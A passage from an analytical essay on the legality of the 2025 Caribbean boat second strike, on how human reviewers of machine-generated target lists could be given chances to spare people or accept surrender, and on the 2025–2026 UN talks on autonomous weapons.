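Members of Congress later watched the video and disagreed about what it showed. Several of them told Vazquez and Robertson, in *Video shows second strike hit before survivors could flip naro-boat, lawmakers say*, that the men were trying to turn the hull over. One of The Intercept's sources said they certainly were not trying to do that. Sources told both The Intercept and CBS News, in *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack*, that the men waved at the sky. They could have been calling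 for help, trying to surrender or pleading not to be hit by another missile. But Adam Smith, a Democratic congressman who condemned the strike, said they weren't signalling to anybody.

These disagreements matter less than they seem to. The law protects helpless shipwrecked people whether or not they signal, so the men did not need to wave. Turning a boat over is also not a hostile act if the people doing it are only trying not to drown.

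The case for the second strike depends on treating the drug run itself as fighting. AllSides' *Survivors of Boat Strike Were Actively Continuing Drug Mission* (2025) reports that Bradley and his legal adviser had concluded that the survivors were trying to continue the run. Bradley told lawmakers that he believed there was cocaine in the floating part of the hull, and that the men might drift ashore or meet another vessel. But he also reportedly told them that the men did not appear to have any way to call for help, according to a CNN report carried by Newswav. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer who advised special operations forces, called the argument about calling for help flimsy, and said that even if the men had radioed someone, that would not have made them combatants who could be killed.

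A second defence is that the target was the wreck. Two people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that the strike was needed to sink the vessel (AP's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike*). The Intercept describes a classified Justice Department opinion that treats the drugs as a lawful target because selling them pays for the cartels' weapons. If the opinion is right, the men's deaths might count as incidental harm, but Bradley would still have had to show that destroying a quarter of a boat justified two deaths. This defence also assumes that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many experts on the law of war deny that, and in their view even the first strike unlawfully killed civilians.

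Bradley had more freedom than the helicopter crew in 2007. The Washington Post had reported that he was carrying out a spoken directive from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to kill everybody on board. Lawmakers cited by CBS News said Bradley testified that there was no such order. If his testimony is accurate, he could have let the men live without disobeying anyone. Bradley had the authority to decide, but some of the uniformed personnel who watched the second strike live, or saw briefing slides afterwards, were disturbed by it and asked why they were killing stranded people who posed no threat.

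The military could have left the men on the wreck and sent for help. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026) reported that, after a strike in June 2026 left six survivors, the military said it had notified the Coast Guard. But holding fire does not save survivors at sea unless someone reaches them. The military had also notified the Coast Guard about two survivors of a strike five days earlier, and the Coast Guard gave up that search after a day without finding anyone.

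### How watching differs from reading a file

| Case | What the attackers saw | How long they had | Who decided | Way to take prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faylakah, 1991 | White flags and clothing | Three or four days | Senior officers | Marines, helicopters and a ship |
| Near Baghdad, 2007 | Two men "wanting to surrender", then driving off | Unknown | Officers who cleared the attack, after a lawyer's advice | Ground troops, if any were near enough |
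| Near Bakhmut, 2023 | A soldier gesturing from a trench | Long enough to drop him a note | The drone crew and their commanders | He followed the drone on foot |
| Caribbean, 2025 | Two men on a capsized hull | About 45 minutes | Admiral Bradley | A ship or helicopter, if one could reach them |

The Americans at Faylakah probably did not know the name of any man waving a bedsheet, but they did not need names to see that the men were surrendering. A reviewer working from a file may know a man's name, phone number and relatives, but if the man surrendered an hour ago, the file will not show it. The drone crew at Bakhmut could also make a proposal to the man below and see whether he accepted, while a reviewer can question an analyst but cannot communicate with the man in the file.

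In the 2007 case, the lawyer resembles a reviewer more than the crew do. Unless he had the helicopter's video, he was judging two men from a short description, and he answered with a rule about aircraft in general. He might have given better advice if he had asked whether the men still had their hands up. The crew could have told him, because the attack was still under way, whereas a reviewer who approves a list entry two days before a strike has nobody to ask what the person will be doing when it happens.

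The boat case resembles an approved list entry that goes back to the decision-maker because the facts have changed. Bradley learned that two people had survived and could no longer sail anywhere. He had 45 minutes to reconsider, did so, and concluded that they were still targets. A reviewer who learned that a listed man was badly wounded might likewise decide that he was still a target.

The people in these cases were also outdoors, and most of them knew someone was watching, unlike a man asleep at home. The Iraqis on Faylakah heard an engine, and the men on the hull had already survived one missile.

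People can therefore surrender to attackers watching on a screen or from a cockpit, but attackers who see helpless people sometimes kill them anyway. How often each happens is unknown. The New York Times's three peaceful surrenders and one killing don't show that helicopter crews in Iraq spared three people out of four, because incident logs can omit an apparent surrender. In July 2004 an Apache crew killed a man who had got out of his car and appeared to be surrendering. This is known only because the video leaked. The log includes the destroyed vehicle and the man's death beside the road, but no gesture of surrender.

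Mercy leaves even less evidence than an accepted surrender, which produces prisoners who must be accounted for. A crew who see a lawful target bathing in a river and fly on may have nothing to report, and may prefer not to explain their decision.

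## Ways to give a reviewer a real chance to hold fire

A helicopter crew can spare a man they see bathing in a river, but a reviewer working through a list doesn't see the people on it. To give reviewers a similar chance to hold fire, an army could change when they look, how many files they get, or what they may refuse. Each change would require more staff or aircraft, or reduce surprise, and none would protect everyone on the list.

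### Looking again before the bomb falls

The most direct remedy is to watch the target on camera shortly before the weapon is released, with a line open to someone who can cancel the strike. This would help a person who deserted or was hurt after the review. At the pace Israel reported in late 2023, more than 400 targets a day, watching each target for an hour would keep about 17 drones in the air around the clock, with more on the ground refuelling. Many of those targets were tunnels or empty buildings, so watching only the people would take fewer drones.

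A drone over a house mostly films the roof. If nobody comes out for an hour, the targeted man may be asleep, badly wounded or somewhere else. Watching is much more useful if the army waits until he is outdoors, but it may lose him by waiting.

Sari (2026) gives legal grounds for checking a target late. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and picking out the particular person or object. He argues that the duty concerns whoever the weapon will hit, and that it isn't fulfilled until someone or something has identified that person. A commander therefore can't have finished verifying when he switches on a weapon that has yet to choose its target.

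A name put on an army's list on Monday doesn't establish who is in the bed on Thursday, especially if the army is tracking a phone that the named man may have given to his brother. His legal status can also change after Monday. Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but his reasoning seems to count against treating Tuesday's approval as final.

Approvals that expire would cost less than drones if the army designed them sensibly. It could forbid any strike unless someone had reviewed the target in the previous six hours. Reviewers would then recheck only the people the army was about to attack. At 400 people a day and half an hour each, that would take 25 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If every approval on a list of 37,000 lapsed after a day instead, the renewals would take more than 2,300 reviewers, and the army would soon be renewing approvals with a click.

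A single time limit for the whole file is crude, because the facts in it go out of date at different rates. A man's location may be wrong within minutes, and the number of people in his house may change by evening, while his role in the group may stay the same for years. A program could show the date of each fact and block the strike if any fact was too old for its kind.

Renewing an approval does nothing if Thursday's reviewer only rereads Monday's file, so the rule would have to require new evidence as well as a new signature. That would make it harder to strike people about whom little new information arrives, who will include both deserters living quietly and the group's most careful fighters.

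### One person who can stop the strike

The person who learns that the man nominated on Monday has deserted may not be the person with the authority to cancel the strike. An army could name one officer on each strike order, let that officer cancel the strike at any time before impact, and tell everyone who collects intelligence on the target how to reach the officer. This needs a duty roster and a reliable line, which most armies already have.

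After release, an officer can call off a strike only if the weapon still accepts commands, and an unguided bomb does not. But the fall is short, and news about a target is much more likely to arrive in the hours before release. An army that could afford only unguided bombs would still get most of the benefit of letting an officer call off strikes.

Zając similarly proposes that soldiers who accompany autonomous weapons should be able to switch them out of fully autonomous mode when a case is too complex for the machines' rules, as with the six-year-old spotter in Scharre's story.

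The officer should also oversee few enough strikes to keep track of them all. If aircraft are due to bomb 40 houses at 5 a.m. and he is responsible for every strike, he is unlikely to notice a message about one of them.

Limiting the number of targets per reviewer addresses the same problem earlier in the chain. At half an hour a file, a reviewer would get through 16 in an eight-hour day. The limit would reduce fatigue, and perhaps the habit of treating people as entries on a list, but it would not ensure that reviewers read the files. At 20 seconds each, the officer known as B. could have finished his 16 voice checks in under six minutes. Reviewers would also have to answer questions in writing, such as how old the man is and when somebody last saw him.

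Commanders will most want to lift such a limit in the first days of a war, when they have the most targets and are least patient. The limit would do the most good then, because reviewers are also likely to be angriest.

### Permission to spare a lawful target

None of these measures lets a reviewer spare a man who belongs on the list. To allow that, the screen needs a third button, beside "valid" and "invalid", for declining a strike on someone the reviewer accepts is a lawful target. The reviewer would not have to give a reason. The software would not treat the refusal as evidence that the man was a civilian, and the army could count how often its reviewers showed mercy.

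Commanders would worry that a reviewer might abuse the power to refuse a strike, by sparing his cousin or by rejecting a whole list because he opposes the war. Zając would add that the reviewer's comrades, who had no say, bear the risk when he spares someone. An army could meet both worries by sending each refused entry to the commander, who knows more about the campaign and has the authority to accept risk on his soldiers' behalf. But if the commander always approves the strike, reviewers will stop refusing.

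A reviewer's refusal could instead stop anyone from approving the strike for a week, unless the commander certified that the man posed an urgent threat, such as being about to fire a rocket. For a junior fighter on a list of thousands, the delay would put the army at very little disadvantage.

The button alone can't move a reviewer to mercy, so the file would also have to include some details that an efficient analyst leaves out, such as the man's age, whether someone forced him to fight, and who lives with him. Approving people's deaths after reading about them in this way would be harder than checking voices, and some officers would ask to leave the job.

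### A number to call and somewhere to walk to

Sparrow considers whether armies could carry "surrender beacons", devices that would send an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. He finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, less plausible if every infantry unit must have one, and wildly implausible for militias and insurgents, who could not equip their members.

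A man whom a program has listed because of his phone could use that phone to surrender. An army could broadcast a number to the whole territory without revealing who was on its list. When someone called, an officer would freeze his entry and tell him where and when to walk and how to hold his hands. Ukraine's instructions for surrendering to drones show that an army can publish such a procedure during a war.

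A machine would still have to recognise other signals unless beacons became the only valid way to surrender. Sparrow notes that such a rule would be disastrous for soldiers who had lost their beacons. A telephone line carries the same danger if officers start treating a man's failure to call as proof that he means to fight on. He may have no phone signal, or fear that his own side is listening.

Some fighters would call only to gain time. Sparrow describes a related difficulty with machines that cannot take prisoners. If a soldier surrenders to one and no troops come to collect him, he could rightfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, so armies might come to suspect every surrender to a machine. A deadline would limit this problem for surrenders by telephone. The caller would be safe for as long as he reasonably needed to reach the meeting point, and his entry on the list would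 become active again if he did not arrive and had no good excuse.

The line would not help a man who is asleep or unconscious. It might help someone who was never a fighter, if he suspected he was on the list. But he would be calling to appeal rather than surrender, and the officer who answered would need time to check his story.

Soldiers sent to capture the target could see his wounds and accept his surrender, but the mission would put them in danger. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) reject a legal duty to use the least harmful means against an enemy in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*. The High Level Military Group, whose report is summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Complex Battlefield*, claims more broadly that troops "are exposed to greater danger, and indeed die" because of the care they take to fight lawfully. A raid, like a bombing,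 can also kill the target's children.

An army could accept all this and still make reviewers record whether anyone had considered an arrest and why it was not feasible. That would take a few minutes per file. Arrests may also become feasible more often as machines improve. A Ukrainian brigade says it has captured soldiers with drones and ground robots, and where robots can capture someone, the danger to troops is a weaker reason for killing him.

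### Whether a machine can recognise surrender

If an army has more cameras than people to watch them, software could watch some of the feeds. But recognising surrender is hard for machines, according to Sparrow, because they must perceive what a person is doing and work out what he means by it.

An object of known shape is much easier to find. A program can look for the outline of a tank, and every ship has its own acoustic profile. Sparrow suggests that a machine might even pick out enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet also fits that description. To recognise his surrender, the machine has to detect that he has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands, perhaps through smoke and from a moving aircraft.

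In 2015, Sparrow judged that reliable real-time recognition by moving systems, in natural light and varied surroundings, was beyond the best computer vision. The field has improved much since then. Pose-estimation software can locate a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in ordinary video, so detecting raised arms in a clear picture is no longer hard.

That doesn't show how well a program would do with a grainy thermal image of a trench. A useful test would include footage of people surrendering, filmed at the heights and in the conditions in which drones operate, mixed with footage of people waving to a friend or lifting a stretcher. It would also report missed surrenders and false alarms separately.

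The signs of surrender a machine must recognise depend on the kind of warfare. Tank crews who surrender usually turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew gather on deck. Combat between aircraft has no widely agreed signal. Sparrow therefore thinks the most promising course is to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender looks much the same every time. He considers infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle the hardest case, and they are the people most likely to appear on a list of names.

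Enemies would also try to fool the machine. If it spared everyone with raised hands, fighters could put their hands up whenever a drone arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. A machine might well detect that a unit had fired on it straight after surrendering. Responding would be harder if the same unit raised its hands again, because the machine would have to determine with high confidence that both surrenders were tricks.

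Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how reliable a machine should be: as good as soldiers are in practice, as good as they would be if they always took reasonable care, or almost perfect. He doesn't choose between them. He says that someone who wants fewer wrongful deaths overall should accept a machine that matches ordinary soldiers, while someone who thinks each surrendering person has a right not to be attacked will want a higher standard.

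When strikes are approved from a list, a surrender detector need not decide alone, which makes its errors easier to tolerate. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of surrenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If ten of 1,000 people observed are surrendering, it will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 who are not. If each flag automatically cancelled a strike, the army would give up about 50 lawful strikes. If an officer instead spent two minutes checking the video for each flag, he could review them all in about two hours.

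Five out of six flags would still be false, and an officer who has dismissed five in a row may not look hard at the sixth. He would also never see the surrenders the detector missed. Sparrow makes this point about weapons that refer only some decisions to a human, who can't correct the machine when it misses a surrender. The detector is useful in addition to a human look before release, but a poor replacement for one.

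Even a perfect detector is useless if no sensor is observing the person. In the strikes the Israeli officers described, the army had a phone's location and a set of coordinates, but no picture of the man for a program to examine. Even with a picture, the program would find no gesture if the man was asleep. For strikes on homes, it would make more sense to have software search the calls and messages the army already collects for signs that the man is hurt or has left his group. A relative who mentions an injury might be mistaken, or repeating what he told her to say, so someone would have to check.

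### Mercy by general rule

Zając doubts that replacing front-line soldiers with machines would remove the most significant opportunities for mercy. People would still command the machines, and they could spare enemies by changing the rules of engagement. He answers the charge that such weapons lack appreciation for human life by saying that only those who write the rules, not those who merely obey them, must fully appreciate the values behind them.

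A commander might, for example, forbid strikes on junior members of an armed group while they are at home, which would be close to Israel's reported practice in earlier wars. This rule would probably spare more people in a week than Orwell could have spared in his life. Officers could apply it without seeing the man on camera, because it depends on his rank and whereabouts, which the army believes it knows. They could have used the alert from "Where's Daddy?" to identify whom not to strike that night.

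The rule would have military disadvantages. Junior fighters could sleep safely and return to the fighting rested, and the army would have to find them elsewhere, where they might shoot back. Some would plan attacks at home, so the rule would need an exception for anyone directing an attack from there. Officers under pressure to produce targets might also start classifying junior fighters as senior.

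Heyns was concerned with the people whom soldiers spare, and such a rule addresses that concern well, perhaps better than individual mercy does. It also avoids Zając's complaint about privates who endanger their comrades.

A rule written in advance does less to address the concern of Leveringhaus, or of Shany and Shereshevsky, who want someone to be able to hold fire during the attack. It gives nobody that ability in cases it doesn't cover, so it would not help a senior commander with a stomach wound, or a junior one walking home with his daughter's schoolbag.

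The rule also spares people without anyone recognising them in the way that Orwell recognised the man with the trousers. The commander who wrote it has never heard of them. He may still have thought, like Orwell, that men at home are undressed, tired and among their children, and that there is something wrong with killing them there if one doesn't have to. A rule can act on features that thousands of people share, but it will miss whatever is unique to one of them, and the argument about recognising an individual is largely about those unique features.

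A rule changes what a reviewer can safely refuse. B.'s team stopped bombing houses with the whole family inside once their superiors lowered the limit on civilian deaths, and nobody needed courage or pity to comply. But a superior can withdraw a rule as easily as he made it. If the army does so in the first week of a war, everyone the rule protected loses that protection at once.

Such a rule can leave room for individual mercy. It forbids certain strikes without ordering any others, so a commander could adopt it and still give reviewers the third button.

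### What governments have written down

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, contains several measures that resemble the remedies for machine-made lists. However, these measures apply to weapons rather than reviewers, and are worded only as steps states "should" take.

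| Remedy | Closest measure in the December 2025 draft | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Live observation | None | American doctrine wants identification to continue throughout an engagement |
| Approvals that expire | Limits on how long a weapon operates | American doctrine tells staff to confirm earlier decisions at the point of execution |
| Authority to cancel | Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel mistaken attacks |
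| Limits per reviewer | Limits on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself | Israeli rules require an analyst to examine each target, but the published account sets no limit |
| Refusal without an error | None | The law leaves commanders free not to attack |
| A surrender channel | None | Ukraine's instructions for surrendering to drones |
| Capture where feasible | None | Israel's Supreme Court required it in 2006 for civilians taking part in hostilities |

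The draft also asked states to reduce automation bias and to give "due regard for ethical considerations", a phrase that might have left some room for mercy. The experts adopted their final report in Geneva in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgment and control, but drops the references to ethics, predictability and explainability. Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening the text.

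American diplomats had already resisted fixed thresholds for human control at the group's March session, the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that its references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, as a United Nations transcript records.

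The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, this excludes a program that proposes a name to a reviewer, after which a pilot drops the bomb. But Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the words "capable" and "combination" could bring much of a network of sensors and software within the definition. A targeting program might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can pass its output to one, even if nobody designed it to do so.

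The harder case is a drone that receives an approved list on Tuesday and finds and kills someone on it by itself on Thursday. Under the December draft, a weapon could still count as autonomous if a human had set the parameters of its targets, which might include entering a name. A US Senate bill published by GovInfo would call a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has previously selected. That definition doesn't specify how recent the selection must be. So a drone acting on a two-day-old approval might be autonomous under the draft but semi-autonomous under the bill.

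The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that governments gave the experts two more years to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it covers software that merely advises a human only if the experts read their definition as broadly as Sari says they could.

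In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's blog, again urged a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would make human approval matter more. An army could try to comply by having a reviewer approve the program's targets before the weapon is fired, and a 20-second review might satisfy the ban unless it specified what the reviewer had to know and how long he had to look.

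Governments are discussing the wider military use of AI separately. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN exchanges in June, describes armed forces rapidly adopting AI for decisions about targets, the means of attack and the risk to civilians. Rules for reviewers would fit more naturally in those discussions, but the June exchanges were informal and did not involve drafting a treaty.
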